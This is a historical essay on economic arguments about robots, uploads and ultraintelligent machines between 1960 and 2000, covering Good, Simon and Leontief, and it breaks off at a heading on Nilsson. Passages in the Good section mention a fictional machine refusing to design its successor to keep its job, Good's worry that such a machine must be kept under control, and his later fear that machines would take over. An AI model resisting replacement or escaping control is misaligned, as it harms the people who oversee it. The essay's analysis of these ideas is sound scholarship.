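# Economic reasoning about robots, uploads and ultraintelligent machines before 2000

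## The economic ideas behind the early arguments

Between about 1960 and 2000, a small number of mathematicians, roboticists and economists asked what would happen to growth, wages and work if machines could do everything that people do. Some considered robots. Others considered an ultraintelligent machine, which would far surpass any human in every intellectual activity, or an upload, a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that brain would. For the economics, these differences mattered less than the fact that all three could supply machine labour, the work of machines able to replace a human worker in a job.

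Few of these writers were economists. I. J. Good was a mathematician, Nils Nilsson a computer scientist, and James Albus and Hans Moravec worked on robots. Much of the writing on the subject appeared in computing volumes, science magazines and small futurist journals. Herbert Simon and Wassily Leontief, who both won the Nobel prize in economics, were exceptions, and Robin Hanson turned to economics partway through. Economists mostly ignored the topic. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), Hanson found very little research on it beyond disputes over when machines had helped workers and when they had displaced them. According to Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), mainstream economists had still not taken up the subject when Anders Sandberg surveyed models of this kind in 2013, and most of the models he surveyed made no attempt to fit such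 machines into standard economics.

The economics that the arguments need is textbook material, and one small example carries most of it.

### Output, marginal product and the wage

A production function is a formula giving output from the amounts of labour, capital and other inputs. Imagine a farming country with 100 workers and 100 tractors, whose yearly harvest in tonnes of grain is

harvest = 10 × √(tractors × labour)

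With 100 workers and 100 tractors, the harvest is 1,000 tonnes. Adding one worker but no tractors raises it to just under 1,005. This gain of about 5 tonnes is the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker. In a competitive market, it also sets the wage. A farmer who pays 4 tonnes will lose the worker to a neighbour who offers 4.5 and still gains, and nobody will pay 6 tonnes for help that brings in 5. So the wage is 5 tonnes, the 100 workers together earn 500, and by the same reasoning the tractor owners earn the other 500.

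This formula is what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input has an exponent (a square root is an exponent of one half). Hanson also used a function of this type. If Y is output, L is labour and α is labour's exponent, the competitive wage is αY/L, which here is half of 1,000 divided by 100, or 5. Because the two exponents add to one, doubling both inputs doubles the output, and wages and tractor earnings together equal the whole harvest.

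Suppose the country acquires 300 more machines. If they are tractors, they are complements to the workers, which means they raise the value of the workers' labour. If they are robots that can do whatever a farmhand does, they are substitutes, which means they can take the workers' place. In the formula, such robots count as labour, alongside the people.

| | Tractors | People | Robots | Harvest | Wage | Earnings per tractor |
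|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 300 more tractors | 400 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 300 robots | 100 | 100 | 300 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 10 |

The harvest doubles either way, but the tractors double the wage while the robots halve it. The robots don't make the country as a whole poorer, but 1,750 of its 2,000 tonnes now go to the owners of the tractors and robots, and a person who owns neither has lost half their income.

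Both effects occurred in the cotton industry of early industrial Britain. Spinning machines made cotton thread cheap, which benefited the weavers who used it. Factory owners then brought in the power loom, and handloom weavers' wages and working conditions deteriorated, according to MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026). Cotton became one of the largest sectors of the British economy, but *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades.

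### When investment can make labour

The situation in the last row of the table would not persist. A tractor earns 10 tonnes a year and a robot only 2.5, so owners would want more tractors and fewer robots. Suppose that either machine costs 50 tonnes to build and that owners can convert one into the other. They will convert robots into tractors until both earn the same, which happens at 250 tractors and 150 robots. The harvest is then 2,500 tonnes and the wage is back at 5 tonnes.

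The wage stays at that level however much the owners invest from then on, because they do best by adding tractors and robots in equal numbers, so labour never again becomes scarce relative to tractors. Without robots, all 400 machines would have been tractors and the wage would have been 10. Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, derives this result for a much wider class of production functions. When firms find it profitable to adopt robots that add to the workforce, the wage drops at once and remains at the lower level while capital keeps growing. In Hoon's model, robots that multiply what each person can do, such as those that help older workers carry heavy loads, may lower the wage at first, but it then rises steadily.

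The workers' 5 tonnes is half of what they would have earned in a country full of tractors but the same as they earned at the start, so whether it counts as a loss depends on the comparison. Trammell and Korinek use the starting wage when they liken humanoid robots to immigrants with the same skills as the natives, whose arrival leaves wages unchanged once the country has built enough equipment for everybody.

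Robots change growth more than they change wages. Economists call an input accumulable if people can make any quantity of it by investing output. Tractors are accumulable but human workers are not, which holds back ordinary growth. Suppose the country invests a fifth of its harvest every year and nothing wears out. If owners can build only tractors, the harvest grows by 2% a year when there are 100 tractors, 1% when there are 400 and 0.5% when there are 1,600, because each new tractor shares the same hundred workers with all the others. If owners can also build robots, the harvest grows by 2% a year indefinitely, even without further inventions.

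Actual economies have escaped the slowdown by inventing things. Trammell and Korinek note that technology that makes each worker more productive has advanced by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. If robots supply the labour and technology still improves, the growth rate rises from year to year. Economists model how fast technology improves separately, using an idea production function, a formula that relates the rate of technical progress to research effort and existing knowledge.

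A fixed factor is an input, such as land, that investment cannot increase. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes economic history as a change of bottleneck. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and population could grow to fill it, so labour was cheap. Afterwards, machines multiplied faster than people, labour became the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. Machine labour would remove the labour bottleneck, leaving land, raw materials and perhaps energy as the scarce inputs.

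A fixed factor slows growth more when it has a larger weight in the production function. If land has an exponent of one tenth in the harvest formula, and tractors and labour share the remaining nine tenths, then doubling both the tractors and the combined number of people and robots raises the harvest by 87%, instead of 100% as before. Each such doubling also cuts the wage by about 7%. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in today's income below 5% and see no appreciable rise, which suggests a mild drag for some time. They also describe a harsher case in which other inputs are poor substitutes for the fixed factor, so that adding machines eventually raises output by almost nothing and nearly all income goes to the fixed factor's owners.

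A falling wage eventually reaches the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a worker, or a copy of one, will agree to work. For a person with no other income, it cannot be much below the cost of food and shelter, but for a copy running on a computer it could be far lower, perhaps little more than the cost of the hardware and power. In the table's last row, the wage is 2.5 tonnes, so people who will not work for less than 3 tonnes leave. If all hundred leave, the wage rises only to about 2.9, which is still too low to bring any of them back, leaving robots to do all the work. Hanson saw that wages could fall below what humans need to live on, provided machines could subsist on less.

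### The debate the writers inherited

Economists argued about machines and wages long before computers existed. The English economist David Ricardo at first held that labour-saving machinery benefited every class, including workers. He changed his mind about workers in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He now argued that a machine could raise the income of capitalists and landlords while shrinking the total output from which employers paid their workers.

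Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. In a normal year the workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit and has £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine. At the end of that year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of goods, which leaves £5,500 for wages after he takes his usual £2,000. His capital still comes to £20,000 and his profit has not changed, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

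Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He wrote that inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings, and that cheaper goods let capitalists save more and hire again. If a country resisted machines, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home, whereas machines at home at least needed men to build and work them. The writers on machine labour gave up the premise that machines need men. Ricardo came close to their case only once, when he considered a farmer who replaces men with horses, which could raise total output while reducing the demand for labour.

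Later economists, among them the Swede Knut Wicksell, doubted that a worthwhile invention could reduce total output. In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, Samuelson (1988) set out to show that Wicksell was wrong and Ricardo right. His counterexample was a robot that "can do exactly the work of one man" (quoted in Hoon). Samuelson kept Ricardo's assumption that the supply of labour adjusts until wages are at subsistence. When the robot arrives, rent and interest rise, but the population shrinks and total wages fall by more than the combined gain, so total output falls. Because this result depends on the population shrinking, the argument does not establish that output would fall in a country where population holds steady when wages drop.

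John Maynard Keynes was far more optimistic in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, which he first gave as a talk in 1928 and expanded in 1930, during the Depression. In the 1930 essay, he used the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and called it a temporary phase. He predicted that within a hundred years, barring major wars and large population growth, the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher, the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over, and a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most people's need to do some work.

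The economist Kaushik Basu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, judged Keynes's prediction about work far off the mark. Keynes's reasoning has a different problem when applied to machine labour. He considered how well off people would be "on the average", but average income can rise while wages fall. In the farming country, 300 robots double average income and halve the wage.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) was mainly concerned with who would receive the income from automated production. It sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum in March 1964. According to Dissent magazine, the memorandum was prepared by W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science publisher Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. Its signers ranged from the chemist Linus Pauling to James Boggs, a car worker. They held that "cybernation", the joining of computers to self-regulating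 machines, was creating almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less human labour. They argued that jobs could no longer distribute what the machines produced, so the government should guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. Their evidence included three years in which output per hour grew by more than 3.5% a year while unemployment stayed at 5.5% or higher, but three years is a short period to support so large a claim.

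About a year later Robert L. Cunningham, a philosopher at the University of San Francisco, replied in the journal Modern Age that the committee wrote as if machines were free. Cunningham cited an estimate that automating American manufacturing as fully as the technology allowed would cost $2.5 trillion, at a time when manufacturers were spending about $15 billion a year on new plant and equipment. He then supposed that the machines were free, and that 50 million robots marched out of the ground and into the factories and offices. Goods would become much cheaper, and the people whose jobs the robots took would face a "monstrous task of job reallocation" but no permanent unemployment. Cunningham was assuming that people would still want things the robots could not fully supply. If robots can do every job, the displaced workers must compete with them for any new job, and can get it only at a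 wage that matches the cost of a robot.

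## Good's ultraintelligent machine as the last invention, and what it would be worth

I. J. Good was interested in what would happen once machines could invent things themselves, whereas Cunningham's 50 million robots came out of the ground ready-made. Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. His best-known paper on the subject, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of it concerns memory, meaning and neural networks, and only a few paragraphs near the start discuss economics.

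### The argument and its proviso

Good's argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability that leaves human intelligence far behind.
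5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step assumes, though Good did not say so, that because people designed the first machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. But Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, and the first such machine would probably be the work of thousands of people over many years. It could design better than any single engineer and still be less capable than the whole industry that built it. Producing a better machine would then take many copies of the first one, or a long time.

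Writers often omit the proviso in the last step. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complained that people almost always leave it out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ends the quotation at "ever make". Without the proviso the conclusion is false, because people would still need at least one more invention, a means of controlling the machine. Good hoped to get that from the machine too. But a machine that honestly explains how to control it is already fairly obedient, so its builders would have to secure that much obedience themselves. That obedience would also have to survive every later redesign, and Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would follow.

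### Earlier versions

Good developed the idea over more than a decade. In 1951, in a review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, he wrote that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it could do its own programming. He gave a fuller version in December 1958, at the end of a lecture on the perceptron at an IBM laboratory. The perceptron was an early artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. IBM issued the lecture in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*.

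In the lecture, Good supposed that a sufficiently capable machine might cost $100 million. Its owners could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". Good thought the result could be a utopia or the end of humanity, depending on what the machines did, so their designers' first priority should be to give them the aim of serving people.

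Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

In a 1962 chapter that Barrat quotes, Good included a step that is missing from the IBM lecture. The main machines would design "low-grade robots", whose efficiency would cause unemployment. Good thought the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to do so to compensate for problems their own existence had created.

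### Bowden's objection

In August 1962 the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that it was pointless to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. As an argument about cost, this was correct at the time. Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost $100 billion, at $10 for each artificial neuron. If investors wanted a return of 5% a year, the machine would have to earn $5 billion a year. For that money an employer could hire a million clerks at $5,000 each.

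Good conceded that a machine of only ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. His reply therefore works only if value rises much faster than cost. On the figures above, the ultraintelligent machine would have to earn $10 billion a year, the pay of two million clerks.

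Good gave no reason for choosing double, and some facts he cited count against it if the extra money just buys more neurons. He reported an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. In the IBM lecture he had noted that a chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as a person's. The extra money might instead go on speed or better design. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, later defended the same step without estimating its cost. He argued that if people reach human-level AI by an extendible method, extending that method will yield something more intelligent, though he allowed that brain emulation might not be extendible.

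Bowden's objection also weakens as hardware gets cheaper. If an artificial neuron cost a thousandth of a cent, the simulated brain would cost $100,000. A 5% return on $100,000 is $5,000 a year, which equals the clerk's pay, leaving aside power and repairs. Below that price, a machine of ordinary intellect would pay for itself. Good expected electronic components to become small and cheap, but he did not use this point against Bowden.

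### The machine's value in keyneses

Because the first ultraintelligent machine would be so expensive, Good tried to estimate what it would be worth. He started from an estimate he credited to Carter, that Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, but did not explain how Carter had arrived at it. He called this sum a keynes and suggested that valuing the machine at a megakeynes, or a million keyneses, might not be extravagant. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about a millikeynes, a thousandth of a keynes. The table converts these figures at the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound.

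| | Pounds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One keynes | 100 billion | 280 billion |
| Value of the machine (a megakeynes) | 100,000 trillion | 280,000 trillion |
| Money that might be raised (a millikeynes) | 100 million | 280 million |
| Simulated brain at $10 a neuron | 36 billion | 100 billion |

A machine that did as much for the world as Keynes had done would be worth one keynes, or $280 billion, which is more than twice the cost of the simulated brain. Even that value is enough to answer Bowden, because human reproduction makes brains cheaply but cannot produce someone like Keynes on demand.

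The break-even chance of success is the chance at which the expected gain just equals the money spent. If p is that chance, then

p × £100,000 trillion = £100 million

which gives p = 0.000000001, or one in a billion. So if the machine is worth a megakeynes, it makes sense to spend a millikeynes on any project with a better chance than that. The whole $100 billion simulation would break even at about one chance in 2.8 million.

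Good gave a figure for the probability that would justify spending a millikeynes, but the online transcription of the paper garbles it as "about 108", with a transcriber's note to check the superscript. A probability can't exceed 1, so neither 108 nor 10⁸ can be right. If the transcription only lost a minus sign, Good wrote 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. This is ten times the break-even probability, and would make the expected gain £1 billion for £100 million spent. The transcription alone isn't enough to confirm that the paper printed this figure.

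At $10 per artificial neuron, a millikeynes would buy 28 million of them, or about 0.3% of a brain. The money would have to go to research that might find a cheaper way to build the machine, which is presumably why Good thought in terms of a small chance of success. He remarked that even this much might be hard to obtain "without first building the machine". The economic reason is that an investor would expect to collect only part of what the machine was worth to everybody, just as nearly all of the value Carter put on Keynes went to people who never paid him anything.

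The megakeynes is the weakest number in the calculation. Divided among the roughly three billion people then alive, it comes to more than £30 million each. Good justified it by saying that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, not by forecasting output, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. With a value that large, almost any project passes the test, including many with no real prospect of success. Good also credited the project with the machine's entire value, but if somebody else would have built it ten years later, the project only brings it forward by ten years.

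Good wrote that the machine was worth far more than Keynes "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He left this uncertainty out of the break-even calculation, where it matters more than the garbled exponent. Suppose a bad outcome would lose a megakeynes and a good one would gain the same amount. If the machine, once built, has a 60% chance of turning out well, its expected value is 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2 of a megakeynes, and the break-even chance of building it rises to five in a billion. At 50% the expected value is zero, and no chance of building it can justify the spending. Below 50% the expected value is negative, so a higher chance of building the machine makes the project worse.

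Good eventually became pessimistic. In a biographical note he wrote for an award in 1998, which Barrat found among his papers, he recalled the opening claim about survival and suspected that "survival" should now be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

### What "last invention" means in economic terms

Good wrote that people would not need to make another invention after the ultraintelligent machine, which leaves them free to keep inventing if they like. In an idea production function, research effort would no longer require human labour and would become an input that people could accumulate by building more machines.

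Suppose ten of the 100 people in the farming country do research, so 90 work the land with the 100 tractors and the harvest is 949 tonnes. Doubling the research staff to 20 cuts the harvest to 894 tonnes. Doubling it again to 40 cuts the harvest to 775, and a third doubling, to 80, cuts it to 447. The country can't double its research staff a fourth time, because it has only 100 people. If machines can do the research, all 100 people can farm, and the country can keep doubling its research effort for as long as it can afford more machines.

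Human researchers might still find work, but nobody would pay them more than it costs to have a machine do the same research. That limit might be high while the machines were very expensive. But the machines would be used to design cheaper ones, and each cheaper design would lower the limit.

Human workers would still be needed after a machine had replaced human inventors. Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, such as designing a perfect harvester, and not the physical work of bringing in the grain. Somebody would still have to mine the metal, build the factories and make the robots. On Cunningham's figures, full automation would have taken American manufacturers about 170 years if they had put all their yearly investment into it. Better designs would presumably bring the cost down a great deal, but Good did not mention any construction in his IBM lecture when he went from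 machines that solve all technical problems to people who need not work.

### What the argument leaves out

Good's second premise is true, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. But making a better machine also requires materials, equipment and experiments, some of which take time however clever the designer is.

Suppose a new generation of machines needs four years of thought and one year of building and testing. Good expected that computers might eventually run about a million times as fast as the brain. If an ultraintelligent machine thought a million times as fast as its human designers, it would finish the four years of thought in about two minutes. The building and testing would still take a year, so new generations would arrive only five times as fast as before. Thought and experiment are complements here, so once thought takes almost no time, experiment limits how quickly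 new generations can arrive. A cleverer designer could use fewer tests or simulate some of them, but Good did not discuss how much time this could save.

Good knew that human designers need experiments. In the same paper he wrote that choosing the right settings for the first machine would take successive approximation by "speculation, theory, and experiment", and that the experiments needed to test his theory of the brain would be laborious and expensive. He did not apply this to the machines' own research. He mentioned equipment once, when discussing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. His reply deals with the machine's motive, but not with who would have to make and pay for the equipment.

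Good also did not say whether each improvement would be harder to find than the one before. If the second improvement takes ten times as much thought as the first, and the first made the machine only twice as good at design, progress slows. Nothing in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine rules this out, so "unquestionably" is too strong. The argument does show that machines could take over the work of improving machines. How fast they would improve depends on how much ability a machine gains by applying its ability to its own improvement, which is roughly what Yudkowsky (2013) called returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*.

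### The forecast and the neural network

In the 1965 paper, Good judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He had been bolder in his IBM lecture, where he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, provided that it came within a hundred years at all. That gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and he proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

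No ultraintelligent machine was built by the end of the century. Good had said only that one was "more probable than not", but he was too optimistic about the hardware as well. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and commercial processors got there only in about 2000. He also expected that by 1980 people and computers working closely together would achieve enough to attract large grants for further development, which would solve the problem of money. This is more gradual than the "critical size" of the IBM lecture, because machines would be useful and attract investment well before they were ultraintelligent.

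Good was much more accurate about what kind of machine it would be. He said in the IBM lecture that most work on machine intelligence at the time consisted of analysing some intelligent activity, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and then writing a program to imitate it. In 1965 he expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel, that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does. He thought it would need to be very good at ordinary language, but its builders would not have to solve all the problems of meaning first, because the network could in effect learn meanings for itself. The systems that later succeeded were large neural networks that learn language from examples.

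Many of Good's details were wrong. He suggested that neighbouring artificial neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters, with more accurate tuning representing a stronger connection. He also priced the simulated brain by the neuron but gave no figure for educating it, a large omission given how much developers of today's networks spend on training.

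## Simon, Leontief and Nilsson on whether workers would go the way of horses

In Good's IBM lecture, people no longer needed to work once machines could solve every technical problem. Between 1960 and 1984, Herbert Simon, Wassily Leontief and Nils Nilsson gave different answers to a separate question, whether anybody would still pay people to work. Simon and Leontief both considered the example of horses, which had lost nearly all their work to tractors, cars and trucks. Leontief feared that workers might lose theirs too, but Simon expected that they would not.

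### Simon on comparative advantage

Simon had helped to write some of the first AI programs, and in the 1960s he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He still expected people to have jobs. He argued this in essays of the 1960s and again in 1977, relying on the principle of comparative advantage, under which it is efficient to give each worker or machine the task at which it is least bad compared with the alternatives.

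Suppose a clerk can process one batch of accounts or settle one complaint in an hour, while a machine can process ten batches or settle two complaints. The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time each takes to settle a complaint, the machine could process five batches of accounts and the clerk only one. So the employer does best to put the machine on accounts and the clerk on complaints.

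The argument shows that the clerk can find work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. If the machine costs $20 an hour and settles each complaint for $10, the employer will pay a clerk who settles one complaint an hour up to $10 an hour. If the machine's cost falls to $2 an hour, the employer will pay the clerk at most $1. Simon admitted that the wage at which everybody found work could fall below subsistence.

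Simon opened *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) with the example of horses, according to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). When demand for horses fell, their number soon fell too, but the number of people does not adjust to the market in that way. This difference alone doesn't help workers. The shrinking supply of horses helped keep the remaining ones worth their feed, whereas a workforce that doesn't shrink has to accept whatever wage will employ everybody. He therefore needed a separate argument that this wage would be high.

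### Simon's equation

The argument concerns an economy that makes a single good, which people can either consume or save as capital. Labour is the only fixed factor. Producers can choose among methods that use different amounts of labour and capital, and competition keeps the cost of a unit equal to its price, which Simon set at 1:

wage × labour per unit + (1 + interest rate) × capital per unit = 1

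The 1 is added to the interest rate because the producer has to pay back the capital as well as the interest. If a unit of output takes 0.5 of labour and 0.4 of capital, and interest is 10%, capital costs 1.1 × 0.4, or 0.44. That leaves 0.56 for half a unit of labour, so the wage is 1.12. The table shows the effect of changing the method or the interest rate.

| | Labour per unit | Capital per unit | Interest rate | Wage |
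|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.12 |
| Less labour, same capital | 0.25 | 0.4 | 10% | 2.24 |
| Same labour, less capital | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10% | 1.34 |
| Automation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10% | 1.80 |
| Automation with expensive capital | 0.25 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 |

Automation halves the labour in each unit and raises the capital by a quarter, yet the wage goes up by 61%. At the old wage, the new method costs 0.83 per unit, so producers make a profit and compete to expand. Input prices must then rise until the profit is gone, and if the interest rate stays at 10%, only the wage can rise.

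The last row shows how much the result depends on the interest rate staying at 10%. At 80%, 0.9 of each unit goes to capital and 0.1 is left for labour. The old method would pay a wage of 0.56 at that rate, so producers would go back to it. Workers would then earn half the wage they started with.

Simon wrote that technology could lower wages only by requiring more capital per unit, which would make capital scarce and raise interest rates sharply. He thought interest rates would stay roughly constant because people save more when rates rise above their usual level and less when they fall below it.

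In one example, the saving takes two years. With the old method, 100 workers use 80 units of capital to produce 200 units of output a year. Employing them all with the new method would take 200 units of capital and produce 400 units of output. Every producer wants the new method but there is not enough capital to go round, so they bid up the interest rate to 67%, where the wage is 0.67 and both methods cost the same. If the owners of capital keep spending 8 units a year, as they did at the start, and save the rest of their much larger income, they will have 125 units of capital after one year and 200 after two. Interest can then return to 10% and the wage can rise to 1.80. The workers earn 40% less than their original wage for two years, and permanently more after that.

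Two years is unrealistically fast, since the owners in this example earn 67% on their money and save nearly all of it. If they saved less, or if another capital-intensive method arrived before they finished paying for the first, the low wage would last longer. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had overturned Simon's result by assuming that the supply of capital responds less fully to the interest rate.

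Simon also appealed to the historical record. The economist Robert Heilbroner had objected in a review of Simon's book that automation would eventually bring unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966 that American unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technical progress. He argued that this showed economic institutions, not technology, determined the level of employment. He expected average income to reach $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, and saw no difficulty in spending it. He called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and the bomb.

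The record supports Simon on the machines of those fifty years. They took over particular tasks, and the people they displaced moved to tasks no machine could do. The record is much weaker evidence about the machines Simon expected within twenty years, which would have been able to do those other tasks too.

### Leontief's horses

Leontief drew the opposite lesson from horses. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief 1979), an article based on his testimony to Congress, began with an oddity in how economists measure productivity. When tractors were replacing horses, the harvest per horse rose steadily because the harvest stayed about the same while the number of horses fell. Judged by that figure, horses would have seemed to be doing well. He made the same point about telephone operators. Thirty years earlier, it had taken several thousand of them to handle a million long-distance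 calls, and now it took a few dozen, so calls per operator had risen as the jobs disappeared and would become infinite when the last operator lost her job.

Pay depends on labour's marginal product, so wages need not rise with average output per worker, though people commonly expect them to. The last remaining operator handles a huge number of calls, but a second operator might add nothing.

In a 1983 newsletter article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), Leontief wrote that a farmer could not have kept his horses and put off buying a tractor by feeding them fewer oats. This is the best reply to the comparative-advantage argument. Suppose a horse eats $4 worth of oats a day and a tractor can do its work for $3. The farmer would certainly use the horse at some wage, but that wage is $3 or less, and the horse cannot live on it. Leontief had similarly argued in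 1979 that a drastic cut in workers' wages would hold back labour-saving machines only for a time, because the machines would go on improving.

He also thought investment could make only a limited contribution. Creating one more job had cost perhaps $10,000 twenty years earlier and cost $20,000 in 1979, and he expected it to cost $50,000 or more in another twenty years. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men per shift. With three shifts a day, that is at least $3 million per job. Leontief did not mention Simon's equation here, but he was describing the rise in capital requirements that Simon said could lower wages. The two disagreed about whether saving would keep up with those requirements.

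Unlike horses, people can vote, so Leontief expected the issue to become political. The average working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, so workers had received some of the gain from machines as leisure. In 1977 it was still 41.8 hours. Leontief wanted governments to help shorten it again and to supplement the incomes of workers and their families, without obstructing new technology.

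Leontief's model for this was a prosperous Iowa farm, which he described in *Scientific American* in 1982. Fifty years earlier the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with horses and simple tools, and had earned mostly the equivalent of wages. Now machines did most of the work. The family's wage income had hardly grown and might even have shrunk, but they lived much better on the return from their equipment. The change was painless because the same people received both kinds of income. Where different people receive them, he wrote, a world that provided everything without work would leave everyone to "starve in Paradise" until governments found another way to distribute income.

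The Iowa family was among the few that stayed in farming. Conversable Economist points out that the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 25–30% to 2–3% over those fifty years, so roughly nine in ten of the family's neighbours had to find other work. The example shows that owning machines can make up for lower wages, but it leaves out that most farm workers coped by taking jobs that farm machines couldn't do.

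Leontief (1983) gave the comparison its best-known form in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*. He wrote that the role of people as the most important factor in production would shrink, as the role of horses in farming had until tractors replaced them all. The comparison alone does not show that this will happen, because horses could do only a few kinds of work, while most people who lose one kind of work can learn another. It is convincing only if machines can learn the other kinds too.

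### Forecasts for Austria and the United States

Leontief had won his Nobel prize for input-output analysis, which he thought could quantify the feared effects of automation. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry to make a unit of its product. By combining the table with the number of workers each industry needs per unit, economists can calculate how many jobs it takes to produce a given collection of goods, including jobs at suppliers and their suppliers. To study automation, they change the numbers for the industries that adopt new machines and recalculate.

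Suppose 80 office workers do all the paperwork a country wants. With computers, the same work takes only 60, but another 5 people have to make the computers. The table includes both effects and shows a saving of 15 workers. Unless hours fall or people want more of something, those 15 have no work to do.

Austria was the first country to apply the method to microelectronics, in a study that Peter Fleissner and colleagues published in 1981. According to Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori's *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (1987), the study linked an input-output table to a population model and a statistical model of what people would buy. It divided workers by sex and by four levels of education. It projected that Austrian unemployment would rise from 2% to 10% by 1990 if working hours stayed the same. In 1982, Leontief called it the best model available for projecting conditions in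 the United States.

Leontief and the economist Faye Duchin then built a model of the American economy that followed 53 occupations and let investment change over time as industries grew. They considered only computer-based technology, such as robots, office equipment and computer-controlled machine tools, and compared how many workers the same goods would require with and without it. They estimated that the technology would save about 10% of the labour over twenty years.

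A saving of 10% over twenty years is only about half a percent a year, well below the roughly 2% a year by which technology has typically raised output per worker. Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000. In most of their scenarios the economy ran short of workers, because the two economists let demand grow but excluded every improvement except computers.

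The same assumption produced some strange results for individual occupations. In the model, the number of farmers and farm workers rose by 46% between 1982 and 1995, because computers did little for farming and the model allowed for no better tractors or seeds. Clerical jobs fell slightly, from 18.0 million to 17.8 million, while total jobs rose by a third. For typists, the authors assumed that word processors would cut the labour needed for a given amount of typing by 80%, and that easy retyping would create no lasting extra work. The second assumption may be wrong, since people may write more drafts when retyping is easy.

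Both models left out a more general effect. Ayres and colleagues noted that automation lowers costs, which can lower prices, and that people may then buy more. In the paperwork example, all 80 workers would have jobs again if cheaper paperwork led people to want 23% more of it. An input-output model with fixed demand cannot show this. In Simon's model, at the other extreme, prices and wages always adjusted until everybody was at work.

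Austrian unemployment rose during the 1980s but stayed well below 10%. In the United States it was above 10% from September 1982, the month in which Leontief's *Scientific American* article appeared, until June 1983. But that was during a recession, and according to Conversable Economist the rate was 5.5% or lower in several later periods. Leontief had seen unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next, but that trend did not continue. He was more accurate about who would benefit, as incomes became more unequal and opportunities for less skilled workers got worse.

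### Nilsson and the new jobs

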